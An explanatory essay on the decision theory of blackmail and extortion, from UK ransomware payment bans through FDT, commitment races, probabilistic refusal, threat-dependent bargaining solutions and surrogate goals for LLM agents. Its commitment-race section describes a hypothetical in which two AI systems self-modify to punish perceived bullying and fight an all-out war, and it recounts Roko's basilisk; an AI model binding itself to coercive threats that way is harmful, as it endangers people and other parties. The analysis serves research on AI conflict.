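Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that an attacker can demand money. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, the second annual fall in a row. Fewer than 30 percent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Victims are refusing more often, but this doesn't necessarily mean that gangs are attacking less.

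A gang can profit even when most victims refuse. If each attack costs it $10,000 and each victim who pays hands over $500,000, the gang makes money on average as long as more than 2 percent of victims pay. It would therefore give up only if nearly everyone refused, whereas the threatener in mechanical blackmail gives up if she has even a slight doubt that the target will pay.

A single firm's policy has little effect in these conditions. If the gang attacks 1,000 firms without knowing how any of them would respond, one more refuser lowers the payment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. All potential victims share the benefit of that refusal, but the refuser bears the whole loss. Even under FDT, the firm should pay such a gang unless it thinks many others will decide as it does for the same reasons.

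The evidence cited here on whether gangs target likely payers is practitioners' opinion. At an early 2025 workshop run by RUSI, a London defence think tank, some of the 38 participants said most attackers are opportunistic and don't specifically target the UK. They also thought UK victims probably made up a single-digit percentage of the world total, Help Net Security reports. If the share were 5 percent and every UK victim stopped paying, a worldwide payment rate of 30 percent would fall only to 28.5 percent.

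### The British payment ban

A law can change many targets' policies at once and in public, which no single firm can do. Between January and April 2025, the UK government consulted on a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, partly to make them financially unattractive to attack. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents supported the ban and 60 percent expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The second figure reflects the predictions of people who chose to respond and doesn't measure attackers' behaviour.

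On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* confirmed that the government would put the ban on ransomware payments into its National Security Bill. The ban would stop hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs from paying. It was not yet law, so there were no results to assess. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the government had given no timetable and hadn't explained how it would enforce the measure.

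Critics of the ban make two predictions that seem to conflict. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion piece from earlier in 2026, describes gangs as opportunistic and says they will redirect their attacks towards private firms. But gangs that ignore who will pay have no reason to change targets. Both predictions could be right if gangs break in wherever they find a weakness and then decide which victims to pursue. Gangs usually encrypt the data late in an attack, so a gang could discover that it was inside a hospital and move on. The ban would then protect the hospital by shifting the attack to a private firm.

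Enforcement matters because an organisation still gains by paying if the ransom and the penalty together are less than the damage it avoids. That damage can include deaths. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that the attack on Synnovis, which provides blood tests, contributed to a patient's death by delaying a result. Among respondents to the Home Office, 43 percent favoured allowing exceptions and 40 percent opposed it. Those in favour mostly cited critical services, national security and threats to life. An exception for threats to life would spare hospitals from choosing between breaking the law and risking patients' lives, but it would also give gangs a reason to put lives at risk.

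Italy and Colombia both banned ransom payments to kidnappers for a time. Jenkins reports that the bans had little apparent effect and warns that such laws may simply lead people to negotiate in secret.

### How well do threateners tell refusers from payers?

Some threateners do choose targets by how they expect them to respond. When Argentina's government refused to negotiate in the early 1970s, urban guerrillas turned to companies, which paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The argument for refusal predicts this shift, since it implies only that the refuser will receive fewer threats, not that the threatener will give up. A government that wanted fewer kidnappings overall would still call the result a failure.

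The kidnapping and ransomware records give much less support to the idea that threateners can usually tell who will refuse. Even if the 87 percent estimate is right and entirely due to selection, conceding made kidnappings of Americans and Britons only 1.87 times as likely. That ratio would justify refusal in counterfactual blackmail, where 1.5 is enough, but not in mechanical blackmail, where it has to exceed 1,000.

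## What if the threatener commits first?

Under FDT, a target should pay a threatener who makes the same demand of everyone, because refusing would not have prevented the demand. This gives a threatener a reason to ignore how her targets would respond. The case for refusal depends on the threatener adapting to the target's policy, but she can try to make the target adapt to hers instead.

### Two stable outcomes

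Suppose both sides in mechanical blackmail choose policies. The threatener either threatens everyone or threatens only the people she predicts will pay, and her predictions are always right. The target either pays or refuses. The table gives each side's result in thousands of dollars, with the threatener's first.

| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens everyone | 1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
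| Threatener threatens only predicted payers | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

"Threaten everyone, pay" is a Nash equilibrium. The target would lose $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 by refusing, and the threatener gets $1,000 under either of her policies. "Threaten only payers, refuse" is also an equilibrium. The threatener would lose $1,000,000 by threatening refusers too, and the target would lose $1,000 by switching to paying. Subgame perfection rules out the bluff in the ordinary threat game, but it can't rule out paying here, because nobody can call off the program once it is running.

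Game theorists have another reason to prefer the equilibrium with refusal. For the threatener, threatening only payers weakly dominates threatening everyone, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. The two policies earn the same from a payer, but threatening everyone loses $1,000,000 against a refuser. If she thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the target will refuse, threatening everyone costs her $1 on average.

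That would settle the matter if the target's policy didn't depend on the threatener's. But the argument has the same form as the causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which defenders of FDT reject. So they can't use this argument to predict what a threatener will do unless they show that the target's policy doesn't depend on hers.

If the target learns the threatener's policy before choosing its own, she gets $1,000 by threatening everyone, because the target does better to pay, and nothing by threatening only payers, because the target can avoid the threat by refusing. If she learns the target's policy first, the target loses nothing by refusing. Each side therefore gains $1,000 if the other side is the one that adapts, but each loses $1,000,000 if neither does.

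Suppose the threatener ignores the target's policy and threatens everyone with probability x. For a refuser, x has the same effect as a predictor's error rate, so the target should pay if x is above c/D, which is 0.1 percent here. A target that faces many threateners can treat x as the share of them who threaten everyone. If that share is above one in a thousand, FDT recommends paying, however accurately the other threateners predict.

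### The baron and the countess

In *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), Stuart Armstrong describes a threatener whose target adapts to him, based on a model Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity threatens to reveal his affair with the Countess of Rectitude unless she pays him. They would each lose 100 units of utility if he revealed it, and a payment would transfer 10 units from her to him. He can reveal the affair or stay silent after she pays, and likewise after she refuses, so he has four possible tactics.

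| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Reveal it only if she refuses | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron assumes that the countess will correctly predict whichever tactic he chooses and respond as well as she can. He therefore chooses to reveal the affair only if she refuses to pay, however much revealing it would hurt him. He could also threaten to burn down his palace and sell his children into slavery, because she will pay and he will never have to do it.

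The model gives the baron what Yudkowsky called a "superior epistemic vantage". He picks a tactic by working out how the countess would respond to it, while she treats his tactic as fixed. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes. Two agents can't both have it over each other, since each would have to treat the other's tactic as fixed while also expecting the other to adapt. But a third party could have it over the baron. For example, the countess's brother could protect her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmails her, as long as the baron treats this threat as fixed.

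In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky objected that the model shows only that a baron can blackmail a countess who is designed to take his tactic as given, not that he can always get this advantage. She could decide not to pay, whatever he does. Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another commenter answered that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this.

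### Is there a "first"?

The same discussion produced two views of timing. On one view, whoever commits first wins. Once the baron has publicly bound himself, it is too late for the countess to commit, because he will carry out his threat anyway. On the other view, neither side commits first, because an agent's source code already determines how it will respond to every threat. If the countess's code makes her refuse, she was going to refuse before the baron thought of blackmailing her, and all she can do now is tell him so.

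The second view explains why a target can refuse a threat without having foreseen it. But it also applies to the baron. If his code has always made him threaten everyone, he had that policy before he met the countess. If we treat both policies as timeless facts, neither agent committed first, but we still have to work out which policy depends on the other.

One commenter proposed a more selective policy for the countess. She refuses anyone who would have left her alone if he had been sure she would refuse. She gives in to anyone who would have blackmailed her regardless, unless he or somebody else deliberately made him that way. This exception stops the baron from profiting by rewriting himself. But to apply it, she has to know how he came to be that way, and the same difficulty arises for anyone who meets a person who has made himself love arson.

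Parfit had considered a similar contest in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a person who always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave can free himself by visibly becoming a person who ignores threats, since the enslaver doesn't want to die either. Parfit observed that the enslaver had foolishly failed to threaten to ignore such a change. If he had, the slave's change would have come too late to help him.

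### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) argues that this contest pushes agents to commit too early. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

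Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other while making its own choices, and gives way to any commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore weaken its position by thinking about the other, because if it works out that the other will never back down, it will have to adapt. It can avoid this by committing before it finds out, but it will then know little about anything else when it commits.

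If both sides commit without knowing about each other, the result can be disastrous for both. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences think about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. They meet years later and fight an all-out war.

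The two standards can easily conflict. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide, and the second has no use for more than $60. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first party $62.50 and the second $37.50, because the first could gain at most $100 and the second at most $60. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, they demand $112.50 in total, and each thinks the other is being greedy.

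An agent should risk a blind commitment only if it is confident enough that the other side is still open to influence. Suppose that a side that hasn't committed gives way to one that has, and that the target expects the threatener to commit if it waits. The threatener faces the same gamble as when she starts the program in mechanical blackmail, so she should commit if the chance that the target is still open is above k/(c + k). If the target waits, it loses c for certain. If it commits, it loses nothing if the threatener is still open and D if she isn't, so it should commit if the chance that she is still open is above 1 − c/D.

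In mechanical blackmail, both thresholds are about 99.9 percent, so few agents should risk committing. In counterfactual blackmail, where the demand is two-thirds of the damage, the threatener needs to be 60 percent confident to commit, and the target about 33 percent. If the threatener is 70 percent confident and the target 50 percent, both commit and each loses $150 million, though neither has made an obvious mistake. Blind commitments are most tempting when the damage isn't much larger than the demand.

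Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who saw the disaster coming would commit sooner than is good for them collectively, because they would weigh the danger against the advantage of committing early. To the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people, he answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only have to alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to that. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

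Evidence from international disputes suggests that a greater ability to commit needn't lead to more conflict overall. A leader who backs down after a public threat may lose political support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated these costs for individual countries with a model of repeated crises. They found that higher audience costs encouraged a country to start disputes, because they committed it to standing firm and pushed its opponent to back down, but that larger audience costs would lead to more peace worldwide. However, governments can usually see each other's public threats, while the agents in a commitment race may bind themselves before they know anything about each other.

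### Would updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless agent seems to have no need to race to commit first. It can do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to, even if it never made the commitment. DiGiovanni grants in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this might prevent commitments that are merely ill-considered. An agent that overlooked a fair way to divide the gains can still adopt it later.

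But an updateless agent ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, such as the fact that the other side has made an unconditional demand. If both sides do this, they are like two drivers in a game of chicken who must choose at the same time. Each has a reason to drive straight if, before it learned anything, it expected the other to swerve. They may have started with different expectations, so DiGiovanni concludes that they can still crash.

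He gives the same answer to people who recommend committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones. The advice works if the other side chooses its policy in response. But an agent that follows it refuses to adapt its own policy to the other side's, because it doesn't want to be exploited. The other side may refuse for the same reason, so the agent can't infer from its own refusal that the other side will adapt.

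DiGiovanni doubts that we can count on both sides independently reaching the same fair policy. Two agents may both try to follow FDT but differ in how they model the problem, what evidence they notice and how they approximate an ideal calculation. They may also have learned different ways of bargaining from different opponents. Any of these differences can weaken the logical dependence between their decisions. He still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than extreme ones, but he thinks the usual arguments make people too confident of this.

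Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent. A threatener gains nothing by committing earlier if the target treats an unfair demand the same way whether or not the threatener has committed. He recommends accepting such a demand with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable, rather than always refusing. Under a related rule, an agent gets out of the way of a boulder that rolls into the road, but not of someone who has turned himself into a boulder to make the agent move. Critics point out that other agents would then have an incentive to pass for natural boulders.

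The reply shows why a threatener who responds to incentives would give up, but not that every threatener will respond to them. A target that never gives in makes itself unprofitable to threaten, but a threatener who committed earlier, hoping that most targets would pay, can still harm it. She may have been right to take that risk and still have met a target that refuses. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve this structural problem, and said he was describing properties that a solution should have. Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress.

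Some differences between the two sides favour the target. A threatener who threatens everyone loses k each time she meets a refuser. Targets also have a common interest in refusing, because each refusal makes threats less profitable. These are good reasons to expect indiscriminate threateners to be uncommon. But in mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if they make up less than 0.1 percent of threateners, and no general argument about incentives shows that they are that rare.

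### Commitments with conditions

A commitment can depend on the other side's commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other player's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and DiGiovanni points out that even CDT agents could choose to use it if the programs can read each other. But both sides there prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. In blackmail and in bargaining over a fixed sum, the two sides disagree about which outcome to aim for, so each may insist on a different condition.

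One proposal is to make commitments binding only after a compulsory waiting period, at the end of which each party can confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others have decided. Two parties could then notice that their demands conflict before they are bound by them. But the delay would by itself create new races, since each party would want the others to withdraw.

Another approach is for each side to keep itself ignorant of the other's policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought a weaker form of the proposal might stop a small conflict between the two sides' demands from growing into a disaster. An agent that doesn't look at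 the other side's policy can't give way to it, but also can't notice that the two policies are incompatible.

DiGiovanni considers Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe Pareto improvements the closest thing to a general remedy, though not a complete one. These changes to how agents interact leave every party at least as well off as before, and they can be made without first settling who should get what. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

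### When the threatener doesn't mind a refusal

Everything so far assumes that a refusal costs the threatener a lot. When it costs less, the threatener can more easily ignore the target's policy. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button that would destroy his $10,000 and cost her $500. If she threatened many people like Bob and always pressed the button when they refused, she would profit as long as more than a third of them paid. In mechanical blackmail, more than 99.9 percent would have to pay.

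If carrying out the threat neither hurts nor benefits the threatener, threatening only payers no longer dominates threatening everyone, since both policies leave her with zero when she meets a refuser. If she gains by doing the harm, she needs no commitment. Parfit called an announcement of such harm a warning and kept the word "threat" for harm that would be worse for both sides. A lender who says he will repossess a house unless the owner keeps up the mortgage is giving a warning. He would rather have the house than go unpaid, so an owner who ignores him on principle will lose it.

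Carrying out a threat may hurt the threatener in that one case but still be profitable overall if other victims are watching. Armstrong examines this in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. In his terms, an extorter says "give me something I want or I'll hurt you", while someone who practises brinkmanship says "offer me something I want, or I'll blow up our deal and hurt you". Both may be willing to hurt themselves too. People can avoid brinkmanship by not making deals with someone known for wrecking them, so that reputation drives away partners. An extorter's reputation for carrying out threats brings in more money, because victims can't avoid extortion by staying out of deals.

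In the comments, Armstrong's distinction became a test of whether it would be worth threatening someone who is certain to refuse, and then carrying out the threat. If it would, the threat is extortion in his sense. A blackmailer who holds compromising photographs of many people might publish one victim's pictures to persuade the others to pay. This can work even on a single victim, if the blackmailer publishes one picture and keeps the rest. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had no other comparable powers to impress.

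Suppose that when the threatener ruins a refuser, 1,500 other people see it and each pay her $1,000. She loses $1,000,000 and gains $1,500,000, so her payoff for threatening a refuser in the two-by-two game rises from −1,000 to 500, in thousands of dollars. Threatening everyone now weakly dominates threatening only payers, and the equilibrium in which the target refuses disappears. This case also fails a condition in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, that carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than if she had never made it.

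A target that decides independently of the 1,500 onlookers should pay this threatener, because if it refuses, the threatener will ruin it to scare them into paying. As with ransomware, the calculation changes if the onlookers make the same decision as the target for the same reasons. If the target refuses, they refuse too, so the threatener spends $1,000,000 to ruin it and collects nothing.

### What logical dependence can decide

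Logical dependence gives a clear answer when only one side's policy depends on the other's. When each side models the other, FDT needs a graph showing which policy depends on which, and the description of the game doesn't include one. If each side waits for the other's conclusion, neither will ever finish. Armstrong acknowledged that the simple programs he wrote for the baron and the countess could get stuck in infinite loops against other agents.

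Even complete dependence doesn't determine which of the two equilibria results. Suppose the threatener and the target run the same decision procedure, which picks a policy for each role without knowing which role it will have. If it picks "threaten everyone" and "pay", it gains $1,000 in one role and loses $1,000 in the other, so it averages zero. It also averages zero if it picks "threaten only payers" and "refuse". It will avoid the combination that costs each side $1,000,000, but it has no reason to prefer the outcome without blackmail unless threats or payments have some further drawback, even one as small as having to write the letter.

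A target's response can also depend on the threatener's policy only if the target knows something about that policy. A driver who throws out her steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. But the blindfold deters her only if she learns about it before she throws out the wheel, so the drivers can also race to commit first in this way.

In 2014, Yudkowsky used the need for such knowledge to explain why people shouldn't fear Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes his explanation. Punishing people later would use resources and couldn't change what they had done, so the AI would do best if people believed it would punish them but it never did. To have a reason to comply, they would need very strong evidence that it would follow through, and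 Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth had the knowledge required. A commenter on the post agreed about humans but worried that the argument would no longer apply once advanced AI systems existed.

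## Is there anything between always paying and always refusing?

A target that always refuses loses D whenever a threatener ignores its policy, and one that always pays attracts every threatener who takes its policy into account. A target can instead pay most of the time and refuse the rest. Someone who makes threats for profit will stop once the average threat loses money, and refusing one demand in a thousand may be enough.

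### Accepting an unfair split, but not every time

Yudkowsky described such a rule in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction, and Mikhail Samin extended it to threats in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. The rule is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10. If the other player accepts, each gets the proposed share, and otherwise neither gets anything.

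Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she accepts any offer, a proposer who knows this will claim $9 and leave her $1. If she rejects everything below $5, proposers have a reason to be fair, but she gets nothing from those who aren't. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts a claim of $9 with probability just under 5/9, so the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 he would have got by being fair. For any claim of $x above $5, she accepts with probability just under 5/x.

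| Proposer claims | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 83 percent of the time | Just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $9 | Just under 56 percent of the time | Just under $5 | $0.56 |

A small disagreement about what is fair therefore wastes little money. A claim of $6 costs the two players $1.67 between them on average, and a claim of $9 costs them $4.44. In Yudkowsky's version, the responder also lowers the probability of accepting by a margin that grows with the claim, so a proposer earns less on average by claiming $9 than $6.

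Other rules also make a fair offer the proposer's best choice. A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting any offer with a probability equal to the share offered. Proposers would then do best by offering half, but the responder would still reject that offer half the time. Samin replied that under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without rewarding greed. The responder accepts a $4 offer 83 percent of the time under that rule, compared with 40 percent under the commenter's.

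Samin's version of Chicken shows how rarely a target needs to stand firm when a clash is very destructive. If both drivers go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Samin takes 2 each as the fair result, because the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Suppose one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability q. The committed driver averages

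5q − 100(1 − q),

which is less than 2 if q is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. Swerving 97 percent of the time is therefore enough to make the commitment a mistake. The driver who follows this rule averages −3.97, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

### How often to pay a blackmailer

In blackmail, the fair result is that the threatener gets nothing. If the target pays with probability q, a threatener who always carries out her threat gains q × c − (1 − q) × k on average. She has nothing to gain if

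q ≤ k/(c + k).

The same ratio is how confident a blackmailer must be before she starts her program. A target that follows the rule makes itself just unreliable enough that she can never be that confident.

| | Highest probability of paying | Average loss once threatened | Loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | 99.9 percent | $1,998 | $1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | 60 percent | $120 million | $150 million |
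| Alice's $500 button | 33 percent | $7,000 | $10,000 |

In mechanical blackmail, about half of the target's expected loss of $1,998 comes from payments, and half comes from the one case in a thousand where the target refuses and loses $1,000,000. The target can pay so often because each refusal costs the blackmailer a thousand times what she hoped to gain. Alice loses only $500 when Bob refuses, so he has to refuse two times in three to leave her with no expected profit. If refusal costs the blackmailer nothing (k = 0), the target must never pay.

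The rule helps most against threateners who ignore the target's policy. Let x be their share of all threateners, and suppose the rest make no threat unless they expect to profit. In mechanical blackmail, always refusing is better than always paying only if x is below 0.1 percent. A target that pays 99.9 percent of the time deters the same people as one that always refuses, but it loses only $1,998 to each of the others. It does better than a target that always pays as long as

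x < (c + k)/(D + k),

which is about 50 percent. In counterfactual blackmail, the threshold rises from 67 to 83 percent. If k is positive and the target knows it, always refusing therefore has no advantage over this rule.

If the target pays 99.9 percent of the time, a blackmailer just breaks even, so a small miscalculation might lead her to make the threat anyway. The target can leave a margin for error by paying 99.8 percent of the time instead. The blackmailer then loses about $1,000 per threat on average, and each threat from someone who ignores the policy costs the target about $3,000 on average.

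### What can go wrong with the rule

The target rarely knows k. If it believes k is $1,000,000 when it is really $500,000, it pays too often, and the blackmailer makes about $500 per threat. The opposite mistake is much less serious. If the target believes k is $500,000 when it is really $1,000,000, it still deters her, but it loses about $3,000 instead of $2,000 when somebody threatens it anyway. Samin therefore advises a target to refuse outright if it knows nothing about the blackmailer's payoffs, and otherwise to pay with a probability low enough that it can be sure threats are unprofitable.

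This gives the blackmailer a reason to exaggerate k. In the ordinary threat game, she would rather hide a high k because it makes her threat less believable. But once an automatic program does the harm, k no longer affects whether she follows through, and a blackmailer who seems likely to ruin herself gets paid more often.

Her reputation also affects k. If carrying out the threat frightens enough other victims into paying, k is negative, so she gains even when this victim refuses, and she won't be deterred however unlikely the victim is to pay. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, effects on reputation probably hurt the threatener in most cases, though this is far from clear. A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that a state that punishes one offender to deter others is in the same position.

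The threatener must also be unable to predict the outcome of the target's random choice. If she can predict it, she can make her threat only when the target will pay, and she will collect almost as often as from someone who always pays. Mechanical blackmail assumes that the blackmailer's predictions are always right, so the rule deters her only if she can predict the target's policy but not the outcome of its random choice.

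When the dice land on "refuse", the target has to give up $1,000,000 to save $1,000. A causal agent would ignore the dice and pay, and a good predictor would expect that. Probabilistic refusal therefore makes such refusals rare but doesn't avoid the dispute about whether refusing can be rational once a threat has arrived. A target could avoid refusing by paying and then making the blackmailer lose at least as much, for example by telling her business partners what she did. But this also requires the target to make itself worse off after it has paid.

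Repeated offers cause a different problem. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game accepts a claim of $9 five times in nine, and after a rejection considers only fair proposals. A proposer can start by claiming $9 and fall back on an even split if she rejects it, which earns him

5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5 = $7.22

on average. Samin suggested rejecting all early offers from such a person, explaining the rule, and rolling the dice only for the final offer. But people also improve their offers for honest reasons, for instance because another deal fell through or they learned what the goods were worth. A responder who refuses to reopen talks loses those deals, and one who does reopen them can't always tell whether the first offer was a trick.

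The rule works less well when the two sides disagree about fairness in good faith. In the earlier example of two parties dividing $100, the Nash bargaining solution gives each $50 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $62.50. If the first sincerely claims $62.50 and the second considers $50 fair, the second accepts just under 80 percent of the time. The first then averages just under $50 and the second just under $30. Together they lose about $20, which is less than they would lose in certain conflict, even though neither was trying to exploit the other.

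They could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness after each rejection, as the children in Yudkowsky's story do until they gradually come to agree. But a target that adjusts rewards opponents who pretend to have self-serving standards of fairness. If it never adjusts, one commenter argued, disagreements about complicated real-world bargains could make the rule lose almost as much as never giving in. Samin thought an agent dealing with strangers probably shouldn't adjust, and certainly not in a direction that favours one side.

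All of this assumes that the responder can see what the other side has claimed. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a responder who sees a claim only imperfectly and must accept or contest it. Conflict sometimes occurs even if both sides know each other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely as the responder's information gets noisier. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the responder's noisy signal, but deterrence may be impossible when the signal is private.

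Samin recommends treating an opponent that can't respond, such as a stone with "Threat" written on it, like any other threatener with the same payoffs. That would stop a company from getting its way by sending staff who have no authority to negotiate, because the company still profits if the customer gives in. But the target still has to tell a disguised threatener from a natural boulder.

### What is a threat worth in bargaining?

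Probabilistic refusal starts from a view of what is fair. Bargaining theorists try to derive one, but in their best-known treatment of threats, the side that can do more harm gets a better deal. The usual Nash bargaining problem takes the outcome if talks fail as given, but Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players choose it. Nash (1950), an earlier version with the same title, explains that one can derive the solution either from general axioms or from a model of the negotiation.

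In the model's first stage, each player declares a threat that they must carry out if the two fail to agree. These threats determine the disagreement point, which is the result each player would get without a deal. In the second stage, the players choose the best joint outcome and share the gains over that point fairly. Each player therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the later bargain.

When the players can pay each other, a simple formula gives the result. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit it to Lloyd Shapley. Let s be the largest total payoff the players can reach together. Let d be the value of a contest in which the first player tries to maximise the first player's payoff minus the second's, and the second tries to minimise it. The first player gets (s + d)/2 and the second gets (s − d)/2.

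Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game that looks symmetrical:

| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| First player chooses bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee an average of zero, and the largest total is 3. But the first player can choose top and end up 1 ahead, whatever the second does. So d is 1, and the solution gives the first player 2 and the second player 1.

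In blackmail, the best total is zero, because a payment only moves money from one side to the other. A threatener who can do damage D at a cost of k can put herself D − k ahead, so Nash's solution gives her

(D − k)/2

if D is larger than k, and otherwise nothing. The mechanical blackmailer gets nothing, because her threat would hurt her as much as the target. Alice, who can destroy Bob's $10,000 for $500, gets $4,750, far more than the $1,000 she demanded. Backward induction would give her nothing, but Nash assumed that something would force both players to carry out their threats.

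Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to any number of players and use it to estimate what a corrupt official's position is worth. If a large number of people need one regulator's approval to produce something, that regulator's position is worth 25 percent of the output. If they need approval from two regulators, the two positions are together worth 42 percent. That falls to 8.5 percent if approval from either regulator is enough. Penalties for refusing approval also reduce a position's value. If a single regulator faces an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, the position is worth 6.25 percent instead of 25.

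These numbers measure how much someone in a given position could extract, but they don't show that targets should pay it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that Nash's solution with threats can leave a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium of the same game. Bob would lose $4,750 in a bargain with Alice, although he loses nothing in the equilibrium of the ordinary threat game.

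The other major solutions with variable threats give the same answer as Nash's when two players know the game and can pay each other, as Kalai and Kalai show in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*. This answer is known as the coco value, from "cooperative" and "competitive". *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* objects that agents who settle disputes this way have a reason to invent new ways of hurting each other. Someone who acquires a free way to do harm that another person would pay $1,000 to prevent can demand $500 for not using it.

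The post proposes changing the disagreement point so that players take a fallback seriously only if the other side would really choose it after talks failed. Alice would not press her button in that case, so Bob would pay nothing. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the post has no principled way to choose among them. A commenter adds that agents would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining so that harmful fallbacks suited them, like the threatener who learns to enjoy arson. The commenter also doubts that the harmful fallback is irrational, because an agent that chooses policies in advance may do best by really intending to use it.

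### The ROSE value

The post's pseudonymous author, Diffractor, later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest case, one player can act and the other can only pay. The payer offers just enough to leave the actor as well off as if he had taken his favorite act, and the actor then does what is best for the two of them together.

Suppose someone would get $200 worth of enjoyment from burning a shed, and its owner would lose $10,000. Under the ROSE value, the owner pays him about $200 not to burn it, while under Nash's solution she pays $5,100. If he wouldn't enjoy burning it, she pays nothing under ROSE, however much the shed is worth. Diffractor proved that, in the simple case, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets a few conditions, including that giving a player a button that only destroys the other player's utility must not change the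 bargain.

With this protection, the actor gets none of the gains from trade. A reader gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and will throw it away if it doesn't sell. The customer pays a cent for it, however hungry she is. To cover $1 of ingredients, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking.

When both players can act, the ROSE value averages the payoffs from two imagined games. In each game, one player has the initiative and commits to a move, while the other does whatever suits it best unless paid to do something else. The player with the initiative claims as much as the other would concede, and the other keeps the rest.

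The free button still has no effect, but a threat does have one if the harm is carried out only when the other side refuses, as with the program in mechanical blackmail. If the blackmailer has the initiative, she starts the program and the target pays her $1,000, but if the target has it, the target commits to refusing and she gets nothing. The ROSE value averages these two outcomes and gives her $500, whereas Nash's solution gave her nothing. Diffractor acknowledged that such threats are still profitable, though in proportion to what they extract rather than the harm they threaten. Averaging over who goes first can divide the stakes of a commitment race, but only if both sides agree to average.

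### Surrogate goals

Bargaining solutions and probabilistic refusal are meant to limit what a threatener gains. A surrogate goal is meant to make the threat harmless if she carries it out, without changing what she gains. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example of two businesses.

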